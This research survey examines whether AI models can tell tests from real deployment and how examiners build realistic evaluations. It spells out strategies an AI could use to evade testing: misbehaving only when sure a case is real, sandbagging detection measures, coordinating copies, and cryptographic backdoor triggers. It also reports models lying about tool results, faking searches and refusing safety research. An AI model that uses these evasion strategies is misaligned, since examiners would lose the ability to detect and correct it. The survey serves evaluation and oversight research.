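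Collusion works only if every copy settles on the same rule and applies it reliably. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not investigate collusion, but they expect that examiners could discover it in current and near-future models, and they saw no reasoning about colluding. The absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence for some models than for others, because Sonnet 4.6's transcripts always contained readable reasoning, but Opus 4.8's contained only summaries, and some of GPT-5.5's contained neither.

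Substituting Opus 4.8 for GPT-5.5 shows that builders can use another model as critic or selector, the safeguard suggested earlier. They also have every rejected draft, so they can check whether the chosen ones share a feature that realism does not explain. In the example, the first sentence would have an even number of words in 94% of the chosen messages, compared with half of the first drafts. Builders could discover this by counting words, but only if they thought to do so. A classifier trained to separate chosen drafts from rejected ones could check for a wider range of features, though it would also pick up improvements in realism.

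Dishonesty could distort the evidence on detection as well. Most of these measurements come from asking a model whether a transcript is a test, on the assumption that it answers honestly. *EvalDetectBench* notes that nobody has checked this assumption. High scores are more trustworthy than low ones, because a model can hide its ability by answering badly but can't reach an AUC of 0.89 without being able to recognize tests.

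### Whether test builders are keeping up

One proposed remedy is to let the tested model write its own tests, so that the generator is never less capable than the model it tests. Under the standard method, Sonnet 4.6 won 10% of comparisons against itself and Opus 4.7 won 3%. Equal capability was not enough to make the tests undetectable, and the gap was wider for the more capable model. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the hope that generators improve as fast as detectors.

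More computation helps, with diminishing returns. When Opus 4.7 wrote the tests, win rates levelled off at a different value for each tested model as the number of rounds grew. Nothing in these results suggests that enough rounds would bring the most capable models to 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest concentrating the effort on a few crucial turns, which would use less computation but leave flaws elsewhere for the model to find.

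People can contribute facts about real use, which neither computation nor a better generator provides. Kissane and colleagues achieved their large gain in realism with such materials. Human editors can also notice when a more realistic scene no longer tests anything. They are less suited to finding subtle clues, since a model may react to patterns that a person would not see. They would also have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

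These results cannot show whether the gap is closing, because each study captures only one moment. Win rates are also a poor way to track a decline, since a rate of 1% has almost no room to fall. The rates come from AI judges that nobody has validated for this purpose, and Ahlqvist and colleagues found some inconsistent rankings, in which transcript A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

A better experiment would keep the scenarios, comparison transcripts and computing budget fixed, and have each new model write and judge its own tests. If the refined win rate stayed level across generations, models' ability to write realistic tests would be improving as fast as their ability to detect them. The closest existing figures are 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 11% for Opus 4.7. These suggest a widening gap between the two abilities, although the two runs used different versions of the method.

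## Building tests from real deployment data

Test builders can avoid much of this contest by selecting real conversations instead of inventing them. A developer with records of ten million conversations can search them for the situation it wants to test and give a matching conversation to a new model. Real users wrote the messages, so they contain no marks of a simulated user. The builder can use these samples without understanding why people write as they do or computing how likely any message is.

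### Drawing samples until one fits

Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* that a sender can hide messages using only samples of ordinary content. For example, most people can photograph a street, but few could write a program that produces convincing photographs of streets. Someone who can only take the photographs can still hide a message in the choice of which ones to send, even from an observer who knows exactly how likely each photograph is.

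The sender and the receiver share a secret key. The key assigns a pseudorandom bit to every possible photograph, with a new assignment for each one sent. To send the bit 1, the sender does the following:

1. Take an ordinary photograph.
2. If the key assigns it a 1, send it.
3. Otherwise, take another photograph and send that one, whatever its bit.
4. Repeat this for several photographs. The receiver looks up their bits and takes the majority.

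If the two photographs always differ, each photograph sent has the right bit with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, so a majority vote quickly becomes reliable as more are sent.

The observer sees each photograph with the same probability as in ordinary communication. A photograph with natural probability p has a p/2 chance of coming up first with the right bit. It also has a p/2 chance of coming up second, after a first photograph with the wrong bit, so the total is p. This calculation assumes truly random bits, but an observer without the key can't feasibly tell pseudorandom bits from random ones.

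A test builder wants to select for content rather than for a meaningless bit. Suppose the builder searches for conversations where the user pasted in a password. Every selected conversation contains a password, so the selection doesn't resemble deployment as a whole. But if the search is equally likely to find any such conversation, the selection has exactly the same distribution as deployment conversations that contain passwords. The model's only clue that it is being tested is then the password itself, and the strength of that clue depends on how common passwords are in tests and in real use.

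The proof requires the sender to draw the next item given everything sent so far, which test builders can rarely do. Hopper and colleagues assume a perfect source, which gives independent draws and can be rewound, and they warn that a human source may not be able to do this. Records of past conversations have a similar limit because they contain what users wrote in response to an older model. If the new model responds differently, the records don't show what the user would have written next.

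### What selection costs

A sender can hide more in each photograph by assigning it several bits and retaking it until all the bits match the message. This takes about 2ʷ attempts for w bits, or about 1,000 for ten bits and a million for twenty.

Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, proved that a sender whose knowledge of the source comes almost entirely from samples can't do much better. Any secure and reliable method needs at least c × 2ʷ draws for every w bits, where c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as the method approaches perfect security and reliability. At that limit, ten bits require at least 188 draws.

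The proof works because a secure sender almost always has to send a document it has drawn. Suppose the natural documents are a random thousandth of all possible documents. A document the sender invents has at most a one in a thousand chance of being natural, so an observer who knows the natural ones will almost always catch it. A sender who has drawn N documents and must send one of them can express at most N different messages, but there are 2ʷ to express.

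The same arithmetic applies to a rare test situation. If it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a builder has to search 100,000 records on average to find one test, and about 10 million to find 100. In the terms of the theorem, this is like matching 16.6 bits. Each further requirement multiplies the number of records to search. For example, if one conversation in 50 concerns a cloud server, one in 40 of those contains a working password, and one in 50 of those has a user who says they will be away until morning, then only one conversation in 100,000 meets all three requirements.

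The builder also has to recognise the right conversations. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are real matches. A classifier that finds all 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations would return about 10,000 false matches, so only about 1% of its results would be real. Someone would have to check all the results to find them. If the classifier detects only blatant temptations, the tests will be more blatant than the natural cases they are meant to represent.

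Dedić and colleagues conclude that any significant improvement has to come from knowledge of the source. Test builders have some of this knowledge, since a language model captures a great deal about how conversations go. In the example, a builder could drop the requirement that the user be away, search 200,000 records instead of 10 million, and have a language model add the sentence "I'll be offline until tomorrow" to each of the 100 conversations the search finds. This cuts the search by a factor of 50, but every test then contains an invented sentence.

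Appending a whole question to a real conversation involves the same tradeoff. Only the question is invented, but it may be easier to detect than it would be alone, because the discriminator can compare it with the real user's earlier messages. For example, a user who has planned a wedding in twenty short, misspelled messages is unlikely to ask next, in perfect prose, how to switch off a monitoring system. The builder can reduce this problem by choosing conversations that already lead towards the question, but this again requires a longer search.

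### Replaying a deployment

Williams and colleagues avoided the search by taking a random sample of all eligible conversations, so that their tests reproduce how often situations arise as well as what they contain. Their records covered about 1.3 million conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026, between four GPT-5-series models and ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The new model wrote the next reply in each conversation. An automated audit then looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counted the known kinds. After OpenAI released the model, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

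The study measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the finished conversation and judged whether it came from production or an evaluation. The other two were searches of the tested model's reasoning, one for statements that it was in a test and one for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will check or score its work.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
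|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Stated awareness of a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |

In the first row, the detector's advantage on the traditional tests is at least 93 percentage points, so the total variation distance between those tests and real use is at least 0.93. Much of this gap may be easy to fix, because the detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

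On the replayed conversations, the detector's advantage was only about a quarter of a percentage point. This is good evidence that the replays don't look like typical tests, but weaker evidence that they are indistinguishable from real use. The researchers used the detector to recognise evaluations in general, and a detector trained to spot replays might find differences that this one missed.

The replays also gave useful forecasts. The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies. The researchers improved their method after the model's release but fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

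| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stated awareness of a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Presenting facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts were close, even though the rates had changed a lot. The last two got the direction of change wrong. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

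The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One used real prompts from OpenAI's standard safety tests that had previously caused models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Both methods use natural prompts, but choosing prompts for their difficulty discards the information about how often they occur.

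The other simple forecast, that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, was harder to beat. The replays were more accurate for 11 of 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So the replays are most informative when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

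An audit of replayed conversations would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they checked.

### Another model's words

A replayed conversation differs from a real one even before the new model writes anything, because an older model wrote the earlier replies. In real use, those replies are normally the model's own. Desai and colleagues found that models can often identify which company's model wrote a text, which suggests that a capable model might notice the difference, although two models from the same company may be harder to tell apart.

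The detection rates for GPT-5.2 don't show whether a model notices another model's words, because that experiment's replays continued GPT-5.2's own conversations. The forecast of stated awareness for GPT-5.4 is more relevant because GPT-5.4 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. It voiced suspicion of a test in 2.7 replies per 100,000 in those replays, compared with 2.2 in real use. Another model's words therefore did not make GPT-5.4 noticeably more likely to mention a test, though it could have recognised them without saying so.

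Williams and colleagues also estimated how much using older conversations distorted the forecasts. They compared GPT-5.4's behaviour when it continued its own past conversations with its behaviour when it continued conversations from GPT-5.2. Any difference must come from the older model's words or from changes in what users were asking. In an otherwise perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

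Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came instead from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which can make a test inaccurate even when its messages are real. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the production system, a problem they have since fixed.

A builder can avoid the older model's words by using only the first message of each conversation, but this loses every situation that takes several turns to develop. If the new model rewrites the earlier replies instead, the user's next message may no longer fit. For example, the user might thank the model for a lasagne recipe when the rewritten reply suggested soup.

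### The first simulated tool result

If the model needs no tools, the test can end with its next reply, and nobody has to invent a response to it. Tests with tools are harder to build because every command needs a result, and a typical agentic task can involve hundreds of commands. The builder often can't restore every outside system to its earlier state, and can't let an unreleased model act on live systems because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Running the model in its real harness, as DISH does, makes the instructions and tools authentic but doesn't supply the results of the commands.

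Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 continued sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun, and a copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To make its results more realistic, the simulator had access to several records and systems:

- The original session. If GPT-5.5 ran a command that GPT-5.4 had also run, the simulator could return the recorded result, including any temporary failure.
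- A copy of the codebase as it stood at the time. The simulator could run commands on it and return the real output.
- A database of commands and results from other sessions, which showed what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- Live network services, which the simulator could read but not change.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them. Each aid the researchers tested also helped on its own.

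This is much higher than the win rates that Ahlqvist and colleagues reached when they took only the first message from a real coding session, although the experiments used different judges and can't be compared directly. The win rate probably improved because the simulator had to invent less. A real program run on real files gives real output, and a recorded error message is a natural sample.

A win rate of 49.5% is still little evidence of how stronger observers would perform. The judge was a version of the same model that simulated the tools, and it was older than the model under test. The researchers had also spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and strengthening the judge. As the experiments with GANs showed, a generator that fools the discriminator it was developed against can fail against a new one.

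There is better evidence that the simulation was good enough to measure behaviour. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. But the researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. The original recording also becomes less useful as the new model does more things the older one didn't. A much more capable model might solve the problem in a completely different way, so the simulator would have to invent more of the results.

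### Real materials in an invented scenario

Kissane and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They begin with an invented scenario, such as the impossible assertion described earlier, and surround it with real materials. Their auditing model can draw on a folder of real system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), tool definitions and codebases. An index describes the contents and suggests when to use them. The auditor picks what suits the scenario and copies or adapts it. In one scenario, it could use the actual code of Matplotlib, a popular plotting library, with a real bug.

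The researchers ran ten tests for each of five scenarios, and the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. System prompts and tool definitions improved it substantially even without codebases. When the codebases were less closely related to the scenarios, realism was only slightly worse, but the auditor more often ignored the real code and wrote its own.

With real materials, the judge's reasoning was much less likely to call a test "too clean". But it mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is more complicated and the auditor has to keep track of it while making up the output of every command. For example, the tested model might search a copy of a real 300-file project for a function name and get an invented list of four files, then open a fifth file that also uses the function, contradicting the search result. OpenAI's simulator could avoid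 this by running the search.

Real materials also made three ordinary coding tasks more realistic, but they helped little in a high-stakes scenario about shutting the model down, which was still recognisable as a test because of the situation it described. Greater realism had no significant effect on cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older Sonnet 3.7, which is known for cheating, cheated slightly more often in the realistic tests, but the margin of error was large.

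Kissane and colleagues had no success with tests of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. They gave the auditor a file of real messages from WildChat users in unusual or vulnerable situations and told it to use them as inspiration. The auditor's own messages did not become substantially more realistic, even when the judge saw only the first one. The coding tests may have gone better because the auditor could use a real codebase directly, whereas here it only imitated the real messages, which produced new text written by a language model.

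In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, the same research programme had a separate model write the auditor's messages. The model, Llama 3.1 405B without assistant training, received many real messages as examples, each with a short description. The win rate for opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, but complete conversations looked no more real than before.

When the judge correctly identified the test conversations, it explained that they told too neat a story and dealt with harmful subjects. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited a harmful subject too, but rarely a neat story. The neat story is therefore a flaw in the tests, while harmful subjects also make the judge suspect real conversations. Real conversations wander, stop halfway and return to old questions, so a test builder might do better to copy the course of a whole real conversation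 than to improve the test's individual sentences.

### Cases that the records lack

Records describe how people used earlier models. If a new model can work alone for a week but its predecessor could manage only a few hours, no record shows what the new model will encounter on the fifth day. New abilities also bring new users and new connections to other software. Williams and colleagues caution that their results across the GPT-5 series, where each model resembled the last, don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

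Use of a model changes over time even when the model gains no new abilities. For the typical behaviour in the study, the rate varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The study drew its conversations from a long period and concluded that recent ones might have given better forecasts. The main study also excluded business customers, programs that call the model directly, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts best describe the remaining traffic.

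Finding rare failures may take more records than anyone wants to process. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimated failure rate afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations give the model access to a user's files, and the builder draws half the sample from them. If the model misbehaves in 0.2% of the file conversations and none of the others, the estimated overall rate is 0.01 × 0.002, or 2 in 100,000. The sample contains 50 times as many file conversations as a random one of the same size, so the estimate is much more precise. But the builder has to know in advance which conversations are risky, and the method still can't find a failure that no recorded conversation would provoke.

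Most outside testers have no such records, because companies can't freely share private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined whether testers could use WildChat instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in OpenAI's private data.

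The public conversations were informative despite their age. Almost all of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones, for behaviours ranging from very rare to common. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking about as often as in real use, although the original conversations came from models that did not show this behaviour. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error across three models was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

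Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often an AI judge found something wrong with their replies to WildChat conversations. For the 11 models that also had published Petri results, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations is some evidence of how it would behave when the stakes are high. The researchers also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, the agreement would provide little evidence about the rare and serious behaviour that Petri was designed to find.

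The public data were least useful for predicting behaviour in tool use. For six tool-related behaviours, including falsely claiming to have finished a task, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat has few conversations of this type, and about two thirds of those in the sample had no more than two user messages. Outside testers of coding agents would need a public collection of long sessions with tools, and an AI company would have to check it against private data to show that it predicts real behaviour.

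## Dangerous situations and proofs of deployment that tests cannot copy

Records of real use contain few of the situations that worry safety examiners most. Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a model would sabotage the training of its successor if nobody reviewed its work. If no company has yet given a model that job without review, there are no real transcripts to compare with the tests, so the distance between tests and natural cases is undefined.

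A test builder can still compare such a test with ordinary deployment, but a judge can then pick out the test by its subject. In Kissane and colleagues' scenario about shutting a model down, the win rate stayed at 19.3% or below. This could mean that the simulation was poor, or only that such events are rare in the comparison transcripts. For harmful chat requests, a builder can check how often judges mistake real requests for tests, but there are no real examples of the shutdown scenario to check.

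A model can recognize even a perfect simulation as a test if the simulated situation is rare enough in real use. Suppose one in 1,000 of the cases a model handles is a test, and one test in ten offers a chance to sabotage a successor, compared with one natural case in 10 million. The model then meets about 1,000 simulated chances for every real one, so it can be 99.9% sure that any such chance is a test. If companies later use models to work on their successors, and one natural case in 1,000 offers the same chance, the probability that it is a test falls to about 9%, even though the test is the same.

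An invented situation may also make no sense to an expert. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Vojtěch Kovařík and collaborators, imagines a geopolitical analyst advising on a made-up crisis in which the trade figures don't add up and the policies are out of date. The analyst may have no meaningful answer, because no coherent situation fits the description. A capable model could have the same difficulty, and its answer would then reveal little about what it would do in a real crisis, even if the model had nothing to hide.

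### Separating the task from its surroundings

Souly and colleagues designed their study to separate the two causes of recognition: flaws in the simulated surroundings and the nature of the task. They recorded the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to copy its tools and its handling of long conversations. They compared real sessions by staff at the UK AI Security Institute with two kinds of simulated session. In one, the tested model worked on tasks that an AI model had summarised from the real sessions. In the other, it had a chance to sabotage safety research.

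If a model can tell the real sessions from the simulated sessions on the same tasks, it must be using something other than the task. If it can't, but it can pick out the sabotage sessions, it is probably recognizing them by their task.

The researchers asked models to pick the evaluation from a pair of transcripts. They also loaded a single transcript into a model's context, as if the model had just finished the work, and asked the model whether it had been in an evaluation. They did not tell the models what to look for.

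The sabotage scenarios differ in the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model works alone. In one, the model has to write training data that would make a model with its own name less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the work by writing poor data.

When models judged single transcripts of ordinary tasks, they labelled simulated sessions as evaluations about as often as real ones, which confirmed the near-chance result from the pairs. The improved simulation also made the sabotage scenarios more realistic. Sonnet 4.5 judged the standard Petri version to be more like an evaluation than the improved one in 74% of comparisons. When models still recognised the improved versions as evaluations, they often cited the high stakes and the sensitive subject.

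The models mentioned the possibility of a test less often when the research had an ordinary purpose, such as improving performance in mathematics, than when it concerned safety, which also suggests that the task mattered. Averaged over all the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, although it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at spotting the sabotage scenarios when asked.

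The separation isn't perfect, because changing the task also changes what the simulator has to invent. It can imitate an ordinary coding project fairly easily, but it has to make up much more about an AI company's internal systems. Some of the recognition that seems to come from the task may therefore come from poorly invented details, which the builder can't correct against a real example.

The study also shows how much a natural case can help confirm a test result. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to assist with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 did the same in the researchers' own work, when it declined to format text describing the study's scenarios because the research involved deception. This is an anecdote, but it confirms that the refusals happen outside tests. The researchers had no similar real case of sabotage.

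### The safe-to-dangerous argument

Task-driven awareness may fade as companies give models more responsible work. Another argument concludes that tests of an untrusted model will differ from deployment even then:

1. A test has to limit the harm the model can do, because the model may be dangerous.
2. A useful deployment has to let the model affect the world, which also lets it do some harm.
3. Tests and deployment therefore always differ in what the model's actions can bring about.
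4. A sufficiently capable model can detect this difference in at least some cases.
5. If it misbehaves only in those cases, it can pass every test and still do harm in deployment.

The claim that tests have to limit harm is strongest for catastrophes. A company can try a new model on a few real users and accept some mistakes. That trial is real use, so the model has no simulation to detect. But no examiner would let a model cause a disaster to find out whether it would. The claim about useful deployments holds more for some than for others, since a model that summarises documents for a careful reader can do much less harm than one that runs a company's servers.

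The most doubtful step is the inference that if the consequences differ, the model can detect a difference. A model can judge only from its inputs. If it deletes a database and receives the message "deleted", the message may be the same whether or not the database ever existed. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a believable test is clearly possible in principle, because the builder only has to produce the tokens that the model would receive in the real case, or a sequence about as realistic.

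This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a model can sense directly that a test is harmless. However, the builder still has to know what the real sequence would be, and part of it depends on what the model does. If the model deletes a real database and keeps working, other programs start to fail and customers complain. To continue the test, the builder has to invent all of this consistently. The difference in consequences may be invisible at first and become easier to detect with each step.

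One objection is that models have limited intelligence, so builders could measure how well a model distinguishes tests from deployment and improve the tests until it no longer can. Proponents of the safe-to-dangerous argument think this might work for models up to about the level of human experts, but not for models far beyond it. They also doubt that anyone can easily measure how well a model detects tests.

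Builders can simulate the consequences using records of past deployments and invented tool results. This narrows the difference between tests and deployment, but only for uses that the records already cover.

A developer might also extend a model's autonomy gradually. The model could first suggest changes to a server, then make changes to a spare server, and finally run a live one. Each stage would provide natural cases for testing the next, and an early failure would do limited damage. This works well against a model that misbehaves whenever it can, but less well against one that waits for a serious opportunity, because the first such opportunity has no precedent in the earlier stages. Evidence of real use also builds up over time, so even if the first deployed case looks exactly like the last test, later ones may not.

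### Why awareness is hard to measure before deployment

An examiner has to see a model act in deployment to measure directly whether it behaves differently there, but the examiner is running tests to decide whether deployment is safe.

Comparing a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a pretend deployment may not show whether it can tell tests from deployment. The pretend deployment also has to be safe, so it is a test too. A model that recognised both as tests would behave the same way in both, and the examiner might wrongly conclude that it could not tell the difference.

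Probes and counts of stated suspicion don't require a model to do anything dangerous. But to measure their accuracy for a new model, the examiner needs examples of that model in deployment.

In principle, the examiner could get around this by showing that the pretend deployment is easier to distinguish from a test than the real deployment is. A model that failed at the easier task would presumably fail at the harder one. But the examiner would have to know how hard it is to tell the real deployment from a test, and a single overlooked clue could make that trivial.

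The model also has to try its best. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a preprint, analyses what an examiner can learn from a model that may not be trying. It describes what an observer can distinguish by dividing all possible inputs into groups that look the same to that observer. A model that makes finer distinctions than its examiner can ignore the extra ones and answer as a less perceptive model would. A model that makes coarser distinctions can't hide this, because it gives the same reply to any two inputs that look the same to it, and an examiner who tries both can notice.

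Behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but they require the model's cooperation to show that it doesn't. A high detection score is therefore more trustworthy than a low one.

Mahran's result concerns exact imitation and assumes that the model can work out what the weaker model would say. Real models may imitate badly, and a more skilled examiner might then expose them. Examiners can also go beyond ordinary behavioural tests, for instance by adding noise to a model's weights. Mahran notes that this has exposed sandbagging in published experiments.

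A reliable measure of realism is also likely to be difficult to develop because it would help solve much of the problem of models that hide their intentions. Builders could use it to improve their tests until models mistook them for real use. They could then train models on those tests and penalise any misbehaviour that people could identify, which would remove all but the rarest kinds.

### A model need not recognise any test

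A model can pass every test without recognising any of them if it behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that a case is real. Kovařík and his collaborators call the ability to recognise real use *deployment awareness*. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations remain informative about deployment only if they allow for strategic models.

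A model that misbehaves unless it notices a test has to notice every test, because examiners will catch it in any it misses. A model that behaves well unless it is sure of deployment can miss nearly every real opportunity and still misbehave in the few it recognises. The essay's example is a model that recognises 1% of high-stakes deployment cases as real.

Measures of average realism can easily miss rare features that prove a case is real. Suppose tests match deployment perfectly, except that 1% of natural cases contain a feature that no test contains. The total variation distance is 0.01. Shown a test and a natural case, the best possible judge is certain which is which when it sees the feature and guesses otherwise, so it is right in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%, of pairs. The win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for the natural case, is 49.5%, the same as in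 OpenAI's most realistic simulation of coding tools. Yet in a million natural cases, the model could identify about 10,000 as real with certainty. It would never be sure that a test was a test, because if the two were equally common, it would put the probability of a test at about 50.3% in every case without the feature.

To rule out deployment awareness, a builder has to look at individual cases instead of averages. If tests and natural cases are equally common, the model can be more than 99% sure that a case is real only if that case is more than 99 times as likely to appear in deployment as in tests. The builder would have to keep this ratio at 99 or below for every natural case in which the model could do serious harm.

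According to *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, if a model reasons flawlessly about its own position, the only complete solution is a test that looks identical to each deployment case. That would require restricting what the model sees in deployment, spending an unrealistic amount on tests, or using a less capable model. Reusing real records can produce such tests only for situations that have already happened.

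The argument seems to require a model that plans across many conversations, which current models may not do. According to the essay, training could produce the same caution without planning. If overseers penalise only the misbehaviour they detect, training favours models whose misbehaviour they don't detect, much as weeding favours weeds that look like the crop. This mechanism is plausible, but the essay gives no experimental evidence for it.

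Kovařík and his collaborators also point out that a misaligned model would base its behavior on the likely consequences, not on whether it is deployed. A closely monitored deployment may be as risky for it as a test, and in much ordinary work it has nothing to gain by misbehaving. The examiner only needs to worry about cases where the model has a low risk of getting caught and a lot to gain.

### An input that no test builder can write

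Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) describes an extreme example from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. The example uses *RSA-2048*, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the product of two large prime numbers, and nobody is known to have found them. Even with small numbers, it is easier to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find 89 and 97 from 8,633 alone.

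Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two factors of RSA-2048. The model can recognize the factors without knowing them in advance, by multiplying the numbers it sees and comparing the product with RSA-2048. A test builder can't write an input that meets this condition without factoring RSA-2048, however realistic the rest of the test is. But if someone one day publishes the factors, such an input could easily occur in deployment.

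Here a hard mathematical problem protects the observer from the generator, whereas Blum and Micali used one to protect a weak generator from a strong observer. Making the generator somewhat more capable doesn't overcome this protection.

The example is contrived, and Christiano did not offer it as a prediction of what training would produce. It refutes the idea that a thorough enough search with realistic inputs must reveal any bad behaviour. Hubinger generalises it to any condition that is easier for a model to check than for a builder to meet with a constructed input. The example doesn't show how often trained models would depend on such conditions.

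Christiano's reply is that examiners don't have to produce the input if they can describe it and examine how the model would respond. *Relaxed adversarial training* turns this into a procedure:

1. An adversary, which is an AI system that searches for failures, describes a kind of input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048".
2. An overseer estimates how likely such an input is in deployment.
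3. The overseer inspects the model's internal workings and estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it receives such an input.
4. Training penalises the model according to the product of the two probabilities.

If such an input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and the model has a 90% chance of misbehaving on it, the product is 0.0009. Without the first estimate, an adversary could describe "an input that makes the model misbehave", which no model could be trained to handle safely. Multiplying by the input's probability gives little weight to descriptions of inputs that almost certainly won't occur.

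The overseer can't check its estimates by running the model on examples, since nobody can make any. It has to rely on tools for reading the model's internals, and those tools have to work even if the internals are misleading. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is also a strengthened form of the model, often with people involved, so the procedure has to keep a dishonest model from corrupting its own oversight. The approach avoids the need for an impossible test input, but it requires solving a difficult interpretability problem.

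### Formal limits of black-box tests

A *black-box* test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, calculates what such tests can reveal about a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Suppose the trigger is present in 1 of 100,000 test inputs. The chance that 10,000 independent tests all lack it is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of seeing it at least once is only about 9.5%. An examiner needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. In general, ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to see a trigger of frequency ε with a probability of at least 1 − η.

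Now suppose the trigger is present in 10% of deployment cases and always leads to harm. A harmless model and the dangerous one then have harm rates of 0% and 10%, but they give the same results whenever the trigger is missing from the tests. An examiner who sees those results has to make the same estimate for both models, so the estimate is wrong by at least five percentage points for one of them. Srivastava's general bound on the average error, for whichever model the examiner estimates worse, is

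error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where m is the number of tests, δ is the trigger's frequency in deployment, and L is the difference in harm rate between inputs with and without the trigger. In this example, it guarantees an error of at least 2.3 percentage points.

Srivastava shows that choosing each input based on the model's earlier replies doesn't help an examiner find triggers that are scattered among the possible inputs without any pattern. Each new input has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being a trigger, so the chance that 10,000 inputs include one is at most 10%. But triggers scattered this way are also rare in deployment on average, so this result applies only to rare harms.

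Srivastava constructs a trigger that is always present in deployment but almost never in tests. It relies on a *trapdoor function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Every input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever supplies the deployment inputs has the key and makes the parts match every time. An examiner without the key has almost no chance of finding a match.

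This works only if the examiner can't compute the function at all. Otherwise, the examiner could choose the second part, compute the first from it and create a trigger. Christiano's example doesn't have this weakness, because the product is fixed in advance and knowing how to multiply doesn't reveal the factors. Srivastava's example also needs somebody with a secret key to supply the deployment inputs, which fits a deliberately planted backdoor better than ordinary use. The theorem shows that black-box tests can't guarantee safety for every possible model, but it doesn't show that normal training produces such models.

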